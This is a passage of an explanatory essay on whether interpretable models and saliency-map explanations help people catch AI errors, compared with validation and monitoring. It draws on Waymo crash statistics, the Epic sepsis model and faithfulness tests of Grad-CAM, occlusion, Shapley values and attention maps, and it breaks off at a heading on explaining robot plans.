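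Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) replies in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is necessary because real lists of concepts are almost never complete. On the bird task with only 22 concepts, a model with minimal leakage classified 47.6% of pictures correctly, while a model with 500 additional unnamed values classified 73.3% correctly and predicted the concepts about as accurately. He also trained the second model to respond properly to corrections by penalizing errors that remained after all the concepts were set to their true values.

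This is a good defense of a model that people can correct, but a weaker defense of one that people can read, because an error that starts in the 500 unnamed values does not show up in the 22 named ones. So, at least with this design, accuracy and readability conflict for images when the list of concepts is incomplete.

### Modular and end-to-end driving

Self-driving cars involve a similar choice. Rudin's claim about accuracy is less certain for them because her experience comes from healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, not driving.

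In a modular driving stack, separate components pass each other results that engineers can inspect. The perception module produces an object list with the type, position and speed of everything it detects. The planning module may turn this into a cost map, a grid in which places the car should avoid, such as the space around a cyclist, have high values. It then picks a trajectory with a low total cost. If the car passes too close to a cyclist, engineers can check whether the cyclist was missing from the list, in the wrong place, or present but assigned too low a cost. (Planners that reason in explicit symbols are easier still to inspect, but they are more common in robotics.)

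An end-to-end network maps sensor data to a trajectory in one trained system. It can use details that no one thought to put in an object list, such as a pedestrian's glance, but it has no built-in point at which engineers can read what it detected. Developers can train it to output an object list too, but that list may not influence the trajectory. Koh and colleagues make the same point about networks that predict concepts alongside the answer, where editing a concept leaves the answer unchanged. Engineers can test for this by deleting a cyclist from the list and checking whether the planned path changes.

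By Waymo's account, its system falls in between. Engineers could in principle inspect the objects it detects, but those objects do not fully explain the trajectory because a vision-language model also feeds the planner. A display of detected objects can also be used for reassurance. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) describes a "pacifier" screen in an Uber test car that showed hazards in orange and red to calm nervous passengers, who had no part in the driving.

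Skirzyński and colleagues used pictures of completed Sudoku boards to measure the benefits and drawbacks of dividing a task into named steps. A bottleneck model checked each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks separately, then combined the results. It could judge 79.8% of boards without help when required to be 99% accurate on those boards, compared with 2.6% for an opaque network. With blurrier pictures, each check became only a few percentage points less accurate, but the share of boards with at least one wrong check rose from a quarter to more than half. A list of the objects in a scene has the same weakness. If a scene contains 40 objects and perception gets each one right 99% of the time, independently, about a third of such scenes will contain an error.

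### People using a readable model

Rudin's argument is about whether a model's stated reasons are true. It does not address whether people who can see those reasons catch more mistakes, and the main evidence on that question is unfavorable. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 laypeople estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and essentially the same predictions, but some also saw how the model calculated them, for instance by adding $350,000 for each bathroom.

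The researchers included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which this formula priced far too high. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the formula stayed closer to the bad prediction than those who could not. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result. On ordinary apartments, people followed a transparent two-feature model no more closely than an opaque eight-feature one, although in the first experiment they reported more confidence in the transparent model's predictions.

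The effect disappeared in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. The researchers suspected that the formula had distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they showed some of the 800 participants a warning that the apartment was unusual. The transparent model again made people worse at correcting the mistake when they saw no warning, but transparency made no significant difference when they did see one.

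The participants were laypeople who saw a single type of model and had very few large mistakes to catch, so clinicians reading a familiar risk score might do better. The researchers also point out that they could design the test for these mistakes only because they had read the formula and seen how much it would overvalue bathrooms. Wortman Vaughan told MIT Technology Review that she largely agrees with using readable models in high-stakes settings.

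Their experience resembles the pneumonia case, in which people found the fault by studying the model before anyone used it on patients. The evidence therefore supports readable models more as a tool for engineers than as an aid to operators judging one case after another. The warning helped participants most with the strange apartment, and engineers can add one to an opaque model too.

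## The case for testing performance instead of explaining decisions

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, draws a different lesson from the pneumonia model. He thinks its forecast was sound and that the danger came from using it for another purpose, deciding who could go home. He concludes that hospitals should use a model only for tasks it has been tested on. On this view, reliability comes from checking a system's results before deployment (validation) and afterward (monitoring), whether or not anyone can explain how it works.

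Someone still has to notice when the tested task differs from the intended one. In the pneumonia project, people noticed the difference because they could read a rule about asthma. A trial that sent home patients rated low-risk might also have revealed it, but only by endangering some patients with asthma.

### Drugs whose mechanism is unknown

London argues mainly by comparison with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century though its mechanism is still uncertain. By contrast, some treatments based on plausible theories have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning, until trials showed otherwise. Researchers also expected large doses of vitamins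 to prevent cancer, but they stopped one trial early because participants at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more lung cancer and died more often.

London argues that when knowledge of causes is this incomplete, a good trial is better evidence than a good explanation, and that a hospital puts patients at risk if it picks a less accurate model because staff can understand it. He wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks on which it has passed testing. Developers would have to compare the system with standard care in trials that measure outcomes important to patients, and to audit it as care changes.

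Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that medicine doesn't treat all its tools like drugs. Only specialists may operate X-ray machines, for example, and they must know something about how the machines work so that they can control possible failures. Developers could also use explanations to discard an implausible model before paying for a trial. Cinà and colleagues still think thorough evaluation should be the default. The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* takes the same position and calls for tests at outside hospitals and on future patients.

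Another weakness of the comparison with drugs is that a model's accuracy depends on the data each hospital gives it, whereas aspirin is the same compound in every hospital.

### Explanations of single decisions

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that current explainability methods cannot justify a decision about an individual patient. Suppose a saliency map marks the part of a chest X-ray where a radiologist sees pneumonia. The same area may also contain the edge of the heart and some blood vessels, and the map does not show which of these features the model used. The radiologist has to guess, and people tend to assume that the model used whatever they would have used.

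Ghassemi and her co-authors accept that explanations can be useful for studying a model's behavior across many cases. In a 2020 talk summarized in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi recommended them for auditing. But she said doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, perhaps because of the population its training data came from.

Cinà and colleagues reply that the problem mostly concerns images. An entry such as "glucose" in a patient's record has a fixed meaning, unlike a group of pixels, so a clinician who sees it listed as a main reason can judge whether that makes sense. This seems right, provided the stated reason is faithful. The pharmacist who knew about the failing kidneys could use such a reason in this way. Ghassemi and colleagues' argument is therefore much stronger for X-rays than for prescription screening.

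*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, which has Ghassemi among its many authors, takes the argument further. Its target is post-hoc explanations for the users of complex models, and it leaves room for interpretable models and for debugging tools. It rejects five assumptions:

- Explaining a model's inner workings is always necessary for trust, or always increases it.
- AI systems reason much as people do.
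- Knowledge comes largely from computation on data. (The paper holds that people gain it mainly by communicating with one another.)
- An AI system can produce reliable knowledge without continuing review by experts.
- Explanations lead users to trust a system as much as it deserves.

The last assumption matters most for reliability, and the experiments with used cars and apartments give good reason to doubt it. The third and fourth assumptions have less to do with whether an explanation helps someone catch an error.

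The paper also presents a paradox. If an explanation were complete, the model would no longer be opaque and would not need a separate explanation. An incomplete explanation needs a second one to show how it relates to the model, then a third, and so on without end. But an engineer can test a partial explanation directly against the model, as with the copyright tag, without a further explanation.

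The paper proposes replacing explanations with verification by qualified experts, who would check a system against established knowledge and real outcomes. Patients would then rely on the system as they do on acetaminophen, whose mechanism is also not fully understood. The proposed steps include standard tests for each field, expert review panels, certificates that record performance under controlled conditions, and audits of accuracy in different settings. The list does not specify how many cases a test needs or how many errors are acceptable.

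In places the paper also calls for experts to check individual recommendations before anyone relies on them. This would take much more work than certifying a system once, and the expert would face the same problem as the operator in recognizing which outputs are wrong.

### What a run without failures proves

Statistics can say how much testing is enough. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

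(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A diagnostic tool that makes no errors on 300 independent cases probably has an error rate below 1%, because a tool with a higher rate would make at least one error on that many cases more than 95% of the time. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the developer would need 3,000 cases without an error.

For a car, each mile can count as a trial. Ruling out a death rate above one per 100 million miles, roughly the rate on US roads, takes about 300 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 474 million miles. Even a fleet with half the US death rate would have only a 22% chance of covering 300 million miles without a death, so a good system could easily fail this test.

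Companies therefore also count injuries and airbag deployments, which are common enough to provide results sooner but are only an indirect guide to deaths.

People can easily overlook the assumption that test cases are independent. A thousand X-rays from one hospital come from the same scanners and reflect the same local habits, so they provide much less evidence about how a tool will perform at another hospital than a thousand independent trials would.

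### Crash rates for a driverless fleet

Waymo has the most extensive outcome evidence for any driverless fleet. Its latest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas, up to June 2026. The company compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
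|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

In the last row, Waymo had about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected from the benchmark. A gap that wide is very unlikely to be chance, so the main uncertainty is in the benchmark. Waymo builds the benchmark from police reports and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For the any-injury figure, it also adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to police. Without that adjustment, the any-injury reduction would still be about 74%.

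The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research body of US auto insurers, reached a similar result in July 2026. It found 1.28 crashes of all kinds per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the study covered 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes, but that Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

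Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics object to the human benchmark because it includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think the comparison mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. That is a fair reason not to credit the planning software with the whole gain, but it matters less to a city deciding whether to admit the cars, since they all have automatic emergency braking.

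The figures are of little use for judging deaths alone. Clubic notes that Waymo has not driven enough miles to report fatal crashes separately. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him, according to *Data*, an Arizona news report on the company's crashes in Phoenix. The 3/n rule, which assumes no fatal crashes have occurred, therefore no longer applies.

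Nobody had to explain any of the cars' maneuvers to produce this evidence. For injuries on the city streets where Waymo operates, it is stronger evidence of reliability than any explanation could be.

### New places and new versions

The main objection to this view is that a test covers only the conditions it includes. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. In May 2026 the company paused its freeway service to fix how its cars handle construction zones. Federal data showed no Waymo crash in Phoenix related to freeway construction, so the city's crash statistics would not have revealed the problem. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo also plans to enter Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028. Results from Phoenix and Los Angeles are little evidence of how its cars will perform in a Toronto winter. The company will first send cars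 with human drivers to map the streets and run tests.

Software changes cause a similar problem. Waymo adds about 50 million miles a quarter, so a 300-million-mile test of a single version would take a year and a half, during which the company would want to release updates. Counting miles driven on older versions as evidence for the newest one assumes that no update made the car worse.

The best-known medical example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, provided the model to hundreds of hospitals, where it scored patients' risk throughout their stay. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan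 and found an AUC of 0.63.

Sepsis developed in 7% of those stays. At the alert threshold that Wong and colleagues studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The alerts also added little to what clinicians already knew. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified only 183 whom clinicians had not treated with antibiotics in time.

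One of the model's inputs was whether a clinician had ordered antibiotics, so a patient's score could rise because someone already suspected an infection. Epic overhauled the model in 2022, as the health news outlet STAT reported. The company made the model rely less on antibiotic orders, changed its definition of sepsis and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. In 2024, another Michigan team studied the original model and found that its accuracy fell to about chance when they counted only predictions made before clinicians had begun to act on a suspected infection.

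This case can be used to support both testing and explanation. An outside test showed that the model was weak despite its developer's good figures, and the test required no explanation of the model's scores. But the test came after hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model. The 2024 result also depended on someone suspecting that the model was following clinicians' actions, which a single accuracy figure for the whole hospital stay would not have shown. A list of the model's inputs was enough to raise that suspicion.

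### Which failures testing finds

Testing is best at finding failures that are fairly common under the conditions sampled, and it can also narrow down where they occur. Waymo's injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were 96% below the benchmark, but its rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below it. The counts don't show why, so an engineer who wants to repair a fault needs another way to find its cause.

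Monitoring is needed to detect failures under new conditions, but it is less developed than validation. According to Infobae, IIHS president David Harkey said that the current system for collecting crash data is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. In medicine, *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) notes that regulators approve "locked" models, whose performance is fixed at release. Regulators' expectations of developers after release are still unsettled, especially for models that keep learning.

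Monitoring also misses errors that nobody records as the system's. When the Waymo car passed the school bus in Austin, it didn't crash, so a count of crashes would miss the error. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, describe a medical equivalent, in which clinicians take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is fine. Suppose a tool detects 95% of lung nodules. When it misses one, the radiologist may look less carefully at the X-ray and miss it too, and the hospital's records will show only the radiologist's mistake. Karraz and Shahin offer this as a hypothesis and have not measured how often it happens. A hospital could check by following up a random sample of patients for whom the tool raised no alert.

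An operator cannot use an error rate, however accurately measured, to determine whether a particular output is wrong. To help operators catch errors, developers can display confidence scores and hand uncertain cases to people, or have software check a car's stated reasoning as it drives. Explanations may also help, but how well they work depends first on whether they are faithful.

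## Whether explanations of perception show what the network used

Most explanations of a perception module's output are saliency maps. A person can't tell by looking at one whether it is faithful, meaning that it shows what the network used, but researchers can find out by experimenting on the network. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent, so a method can pass one test and fail another.

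Two examples show how the main methods work: a network that scores a chest X-ray for pneumonia, and a detector that scores part of a street scene for a pedestrian.

### Gradients and Grad-CAM

Gradient saliency measures how much the score would change if each pixel became very slightly brighter. If S is the score and x the image, then:

map = ∂S/∂x

Software can compute this for every pixel in a single backward pass through the network. The pixels with the largest values might trace the pedestrian's outline in the street scene or form a speckled patch over one lung on the X-ray.

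The map shows only how the detector's score responds to tiny changes in the image. If the score for a pedestrian is already near its maximum, a small change to any one pixel makes almost no difference, so the map can be faint over the pedestrian even though those pixels produced the score. Integrated gradients, a later version, reduces this problem by adding up the gradients along a series of images from a blank one to the real one.

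Grad-CAM uses the network's internal features instead of its pixels. A convolutional network, the most common type for images until recently, converts the image into a stack of coarse grids called channels, each of which responds to some pattern. Let A_k(u,v) be the value of channel k at grid cell (u,v), z the score for the class in question, and H × W the number of cells. Grad-CAM first gives each channel a weight, then adds up the weighted channels at each cell and drops negative totals:

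α_k = (1/HW) Σ ∂z/∂A_k(u,v), summed over all cells

map(u,v) = max(0, Σ α_k A_k(u,v)), summed over all channels

Suppose one channel responds to hazy patches and has a weight of 2, and another responds to sharp rib edges and has a weight of −1. A cell with a haze value of 3 and an edge value of 1 gets 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. A cell with values of 0 and 4 gets −4, which the software sets to 0. The software then stretches the grid over the X-ray and highlights the hazy area. For the pedestrian, the useful channels might respond to legs or upright shapes.

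The resulting map is coarse. One of the networks tested in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) turns a 320-pixel-wide X-ray into a grid of 10 × 10 cells, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide. The network then averages the grid and applies a single layer of weights. In networks built this way, the map's cells add up to the score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor, before negative values are removed. The map therefore accurately shows where in the last grid the evidence lay. But by that stage each cell also carries information from well outside its own square, so a bright cell over the left lung doesn't prove that the left lung produced it.

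### Covering or changing part of the image

Occlusion tests the network more directly. The researcher covers a small square of the image, runs the network again, records how far the score falls, and moves the square along. If covering the pedestrian's legs lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.4, the legs mattered. Other methods cover many random parts at once and average the results, and *OccAM's Laser* (2022) applies the idea to lidar detectors. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) judges masking methods closer to faithful than pure gradients because they measure how the model behaves when evidence is missing.

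Occlusion tests are slow because the network must run once for each covered version of the image. They can also miss evidence that appears twice. If a detector can recognize a person from either leg, covering one leg at a time changes nothing, and both legs look irrelevant. The score may also fall because of the gray square itself rather than what it hides, since street images and lung scans don't normally contain gray squares.

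Counterfactual images avoid the gray square used in occlusion. A generative model redraws the image, changing only one feature. For example, it might make the heart in an X-ray smaller, or replace a pedestrian in a street scene with pavement. The researcher then compares the network's scores for the two images. Unlike occlusion, this method can test features that have no single location, such as the overall brightness of a scan.

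The comparison is only as good as the redrawing. Patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube, so a generator that learned from hospital X-rays might remove the tube when asked to reinflate the lung. A fall in the score could then be due to either change. (A concept bottleneck model allows a similar experiment without any redrawing, since a person can edit the concept's score directly.)

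### Dividing a score between sensors

Self-driving cars often combine several sensors, and an engineer may want to know how much each contributed to a detection. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a reward among players, can measure this. A sensor's Shapley value is the average of what it adds to the detection across all the orders in which the sensors could be added.

Suppose a detector's score for a pedestrian is 0.1 with no sensors, 0.6 with the camera alone, 0.3 with radar alone and 0.9 with both.

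| Order of joining | Camera adds | Radar adds |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, then radar | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Radar, then camera | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The two averages sum to 0.8, which is the whole gain from 0.1 to 0.9. For n players, where v(S) is the score with only the group S present, the general formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)], summed over every group S that leaves out i

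Shapley values for a chest X-ray would treat patches of the image as players in a game and divide the network's output among them. *Sensor Importance towards Observability Degree via Shapley Values* (2025) notes that this is the only division that satisfies four particular fairness conditions.

A fair division is still not much use to an operator. A second detector might score 0.1 with no sensors, 0.4 with the camera alone, 0.1 with radar alone and 0.9 with both. Its Shapley values would also be 0.55 for the camera and 0.25 for radar. If the car reacts to scores above 0.5 and the radar fails, it will still react to the pedestrian with the first detector but not with the second. The original four scores show this difference, but the Shapley values don't. The Shapley values also don't show whether a pedestrian is really there, or which part of the camera image mattered.

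Some researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by checking that its parts add up to the change in the network's output. But methods designed to add up pass this test trivially, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out, so passing it is not evidence that their explanations are faithful.

Testing a network without the camera also requires choosing what replaces the camera's input, since most networks need something in its place. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) describe this difficulty in a related use of Shapley values, which is to explain which properties of an object make sensors miss it. To measure how much the number of lidar points mattered for a pedestrian 45 meters away, the standard method may substitute values from nearby trucks with hundreds of points, more than any pedestrian at that distance could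 have. To avoid this, they compared each object only with others at a similar distance.

In *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025), researchers replaced the radar input of a camera-and-radar network with an unrelated sample and kept the camera input the same. The part of the prediction that Shapley values credited to the camera still changed, and its correlation with the original was only 0.69. This isn't exactly an error, because the camera's share depends on the radar by definition. In the worked example, the camera adds 0.5 without radar and 0.6 with it. An engineer would therefore be wrong to read that share as a fact about the camera alone. The paper's own method gave a correlation of 1.00, but this is less impressive than it looks because the method freezes the network's response to the original inputs before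 the swap, so the radar cannot affect the camera's part.

Computing the values exactly takes 2ⁿ runs for n inputs, which is 4 for two sensors and 8 for three. Hundreds of image patches would need far too many runs, so software estimates the values for images from a sample of the runs.

Some questions are simpler to answer by running the sensors separately. Cao and colleagues gave the same scenes to a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector and recorded which of 187,544 objects each one found. Of the traffic cones, 16.8% were found only by the camera detector and 14.3% only by the lidar detector. For trucks, the figures were 2.9% and 24.2%. These results help in deciding which sensor to trust with cones, but because they come from two separate detectors, they don't show how a network that combines the sensors uses them.

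### Randomizing the network

The best-known test of saliency maps checks a minimal requirement, that a map explaining what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared the new maps with the originals after each step. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them. This network did no better than guessing on new images, and they compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

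Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of gradient saliency that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps barely changed however much of the network the researchers randomized, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without any training. A clinician could find such a map convincing because it neatly traces the anatomy, but it would do the same for a network that had not been trained on medical data.

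After the researchers randomized several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still recognizable in the integrated gradients map. But when the comparison took account of whether each pixel counted for or against the output, the correlation between the old and new maps dropped to about zero almost as soon as randomization began, a change that someone judging by eye would have missed.

Whether a method passes the weight test depends partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed. When a picture has a single object in the middle, any reasonable map has to mark roughly the same place, so similar maps are weaker evidence of failure than they seem.

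Researchers still use the test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapted it to object detection, and Grad-CAM passed it again in 2026 on both of Chapagai and colleagues' X-ray networks. Randomizing the final layer of those networks produced maps whose correlations with the originals were 0.03 and −0.13. Failing the test is a good reason to reject a method for that kind of network, but passing it shows only that the map depends on the network in some way.

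### Comparing maps with radiologists' markings

A test that seems more demanding compares the saliency map with an expert's markings. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) had two radiologists outline ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays. A separate group of radiologists marked the same images to show how well people agree. The researchers then scored seven saliency methods by how much their maps overlapped with the outlines, and by hit rate, the share of cases in which the map's brightest point fell inside the outline.

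Grad-CAM did best of the seven, but on average it was still about a quarter worse than the radiologists on overlap and 29% worse on hit rate. The gap was widest for small, scattered or irregular findings, especially lung lesions. The network detected support devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on the device only 36% of the time.

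Newer networks still have lower hit rates than the radiologists. On 520 findings from the same collection, Chapagai and colleagues report rates of 57.5% for a convolutional network and 38.1% for a vision transformer, a newer type that processes an image as a set of patches, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists.

These figures measure plausibility. If a network detects pacemakers by the hospital's standard label in the corner of the image, a faithful map marks the label and scores zero. A map that always marked the middle of the chest would score well on enlarged hearts, whatever the network had used. The convolutional network's maps hit 96% of enlarged hearts at the hospital where it was trained, but only 5% of cases of pleural thickening, a subtle change at the edge of the lung, at another site. Some of that difference may reflect the size of the target. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge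 that when a map misses the finding, it is hard to know whether the network used the wrong evidence or used the right evidence and the map showed it incorrectly.

A low score suggests a problem with the network, the map or both, but a high score cannot show that the map is faithful. Testing that requires altering the image.

### Deleting what the map marks

In a deletion test, a researcher removes the parts of the image that a saliency map ranks highest, a few percent at a time, and tracks the network's confidence. If the map is faithful, confidence falls quickly. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the highest-ranked parts first, which should make confidence rise quickly. Removing parts in random order provides a baseline. Neither test uses an expert's opinion of the image, so a map that marks a label in the corner would pass if the network relied on that label.

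The result depends heavily on how the researcher removes parts of the image. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven methods on a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and no lesion. They removed patches by painting them black or white, filling them with the darkest value in the scan, or using attention masking, which excludes them from the network's calculations. The table gives the average area under the confidence curve for a random order and for two of the methods, where lower is better.

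| How patches were removed | Random order | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM looks no better than chance when tested with black patches, but clearly better than chance with attention masking. This is probably because the black was far darker than anything in the scans, so a few patches disrupted the network almost regardless of where they were. HiResCAM, which was designed to be more faithful than Grad-CAM, did worse in every row.

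The network was right on only 57% of the test scans, and the ranking of methods might differ for a more accurate network. Whatever the network's accuracy, a hospital learns little from a developer's report that a map passed a deletion test unless the developer also reports how the deletion was done and what result a random deletion order gave.

Poolpol and colleagues also compared how the maps looked. In a malignant case, all the methods that explain a particular class marked the lesion, yet their deletion scores across the test set differed widely. A radiologist comparing the maps by eye would have had little reason to prefer the more faithful methods.

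### Attention maps in driving networks

Transformers provide another kind of map with little extra computation. At each layer, the network computes attention weights, which set how much information flows from each patch of the image, and software can display these weights directly. The weights do not necessarily show what the network used. A patch can have a large weight and still have no effect on the output, because later layers may cancel or ignore the information from it.

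In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (2017), Kim and Canny tested whether the image regions highlighted by a driving network affected its output. They trained a network with an attention layer to predict the steering angle from camera images, using three datasets with 16 hours of driving in total. They then covered each highlighted region in turn, ran the network again, and removed the region from the attention map if covering it did not affect the predicted angle. This left a simpler map of the regions that did affect the prediction.

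Tests on more recent networks also suggest caution about raw attention. In *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026), researchers blanked out image patches one at a time, first starting with the most important and then starting with the least important. A faithful map should produce a large gap between the two confidence curves. On a standard set of photographs, the gap was 0.27 for attention rollout, which combines the weights from all layers, and 0.34 to 0.38 for three other methods. On a two-class task, it was 0.15 for attention rollout and 0.40 to 0.46 for the others.

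Attention did better as an explanation in a three-dimensional detector that finds objects from six cameras around a car. Beemelmanns, Zahr and Eckstein (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps*, masked the highest-ranked regions in each saliency map and measured how fast detection got worse. All five methods beat a random map. Grad-CAM and a map of the strongest attention weight from any layer did best. Using only the last layer was worse, apparently because different layers gave weight to different parts of an object, such as a pedestrian's legs or torso. Details of the network's design evidently affect how well a method works, so one validated on photographs may need testing again on a car.

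A detector also has two outputs to explain, what the object is and where it is. *EIVE* (2026), which presents an explanation method for detection transformers, therefore ran insertion and deletion tests on both the confidence in the object's class and the accuracy of the box around it. The test images included street scenes from cities in Germany and neighboring countries. The method did well overall, though a rival sometimes scored better on deletion. One reason may be that removing the regions marked by the rival took away more of the picture, which helps in that test even if some of the marked parts didn't matter.

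Maps can also differ between detectors that do the same job. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) used a version of integrated gradients to map which parts of a car's lidar outline mattered most to each of several detectors. One detector's maps mainly marked a corner of the car, while another's marked an L-shaped area. Human markings of the car would not have revealed this difference.

### What each method can be trusted to show

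| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | Which pixels the score is most sensitive to, for very small changes | What would happen if an object were absent |
| Grad-CAM | Roughly which area supplied evidence for a class | Which of several features in that area the network used |
| Occlusion | How far the score falls when something covers an area | Whether the covering itself caused the fall, and whether other areas hold the same evidence |
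| Shapley values | Each input's average contribution across all combinations | What happens when one particular input fails |
| Counterfactual image | Whether a specific change alters the output | Which feature was responsible, if the redrawing changed several |
| Attention map | How the network weighted information at a given layer | Whether that information affected the output |

Occlusion and counterfactual images directly test whether a region of an image influences the network's output, but the other methods are faster. Kim and Canny's procedure sensibly combines the two approaches. A quick map suggests where to look, and the engineer then covers or alters that region to see whether the output changes. Operators rarely have time for the second step, so they usually get only the map.

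### Faithful maps of wrong outputs

Even a faithful map may not help an operator notice an error. Chapagai and colleagues tested this with 303,768 decisions per network, at the US hospital that had supplied the training data, a second US hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. They scored each map by how strongly it was concentrated on the chest rather than elsewhere in the image, and checked whether that score separated correct findings from false alarms. False alarms made up between 47% and 66% of everything the networks flagged.

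At the training hospital, the score was no better than chance at telling the convolutional network's correct findings from its false alarms, with an AUC of 0.48, where 0.5 is chance. The network's own confidence, measured by how far its output exceeded the threshold for flagging, had an AUC of 0.65. In Hanoi, 56.6% of this network's flags were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced that to 42.1%, and keeping the half with the most chest-centered maps reduced it to 50.3%. At the training hospital, selecting by map in the same way slightly raised the share of false alarms, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

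Because the relationship changed between hospitals, a warning system tuned on maps at the first hospital performed worse in Hanoi than a system that did not use the maps. Refitting it with local data helped somewhat with missed findings but did not make the maps useful for catching false alarms.

Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false alarm occurs when something in the chest resembles disease, so the network's evidence is in the chest, just as it is for a real finding. The map for a false alarm can therefore be right about where the evidence was and still look normal. Their score was crude, since a map centered on the wrong lung would do as well as one centered on the right spot. A radiologist might notice the difference, but the study didn't test radiologists. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026)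 reviewed 51 studies that did involve clinicians and found that maps of this kind were more clearly linked to clinicians' opinions of a tool than to their decisions.

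## Whether explanations of plans help people supervise robots

An operator who supervises a robot often wants to know why it chose one course of action over another, but a saliency map shows, at best, what a perception module used. For many robots, the choice of action is easier to explain than perception, because engineers write down the information used for planning. This planning model lists the actions the robot can take, the conditions each action requires and its effects, along with facts such as a map. A search program then looks for an efficient sequence of actions that reaches the goal. An operator can ask about the planning model without knowing how the search works.

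A delivery robot might carry medicine from a hospital pharmacy to a ward. The direct corridor would take 2 minutes, but a door halfway along it is locked, so the robot takes a 5-minute detour. The operator thinks the door is open, so the robot appears to be wasting 3 minutes. Overriding the robot would send it to the locked door, but an operator who gets used to odd routes may not notice when the robot really is lost.

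### Asking why the robot didn't do something else

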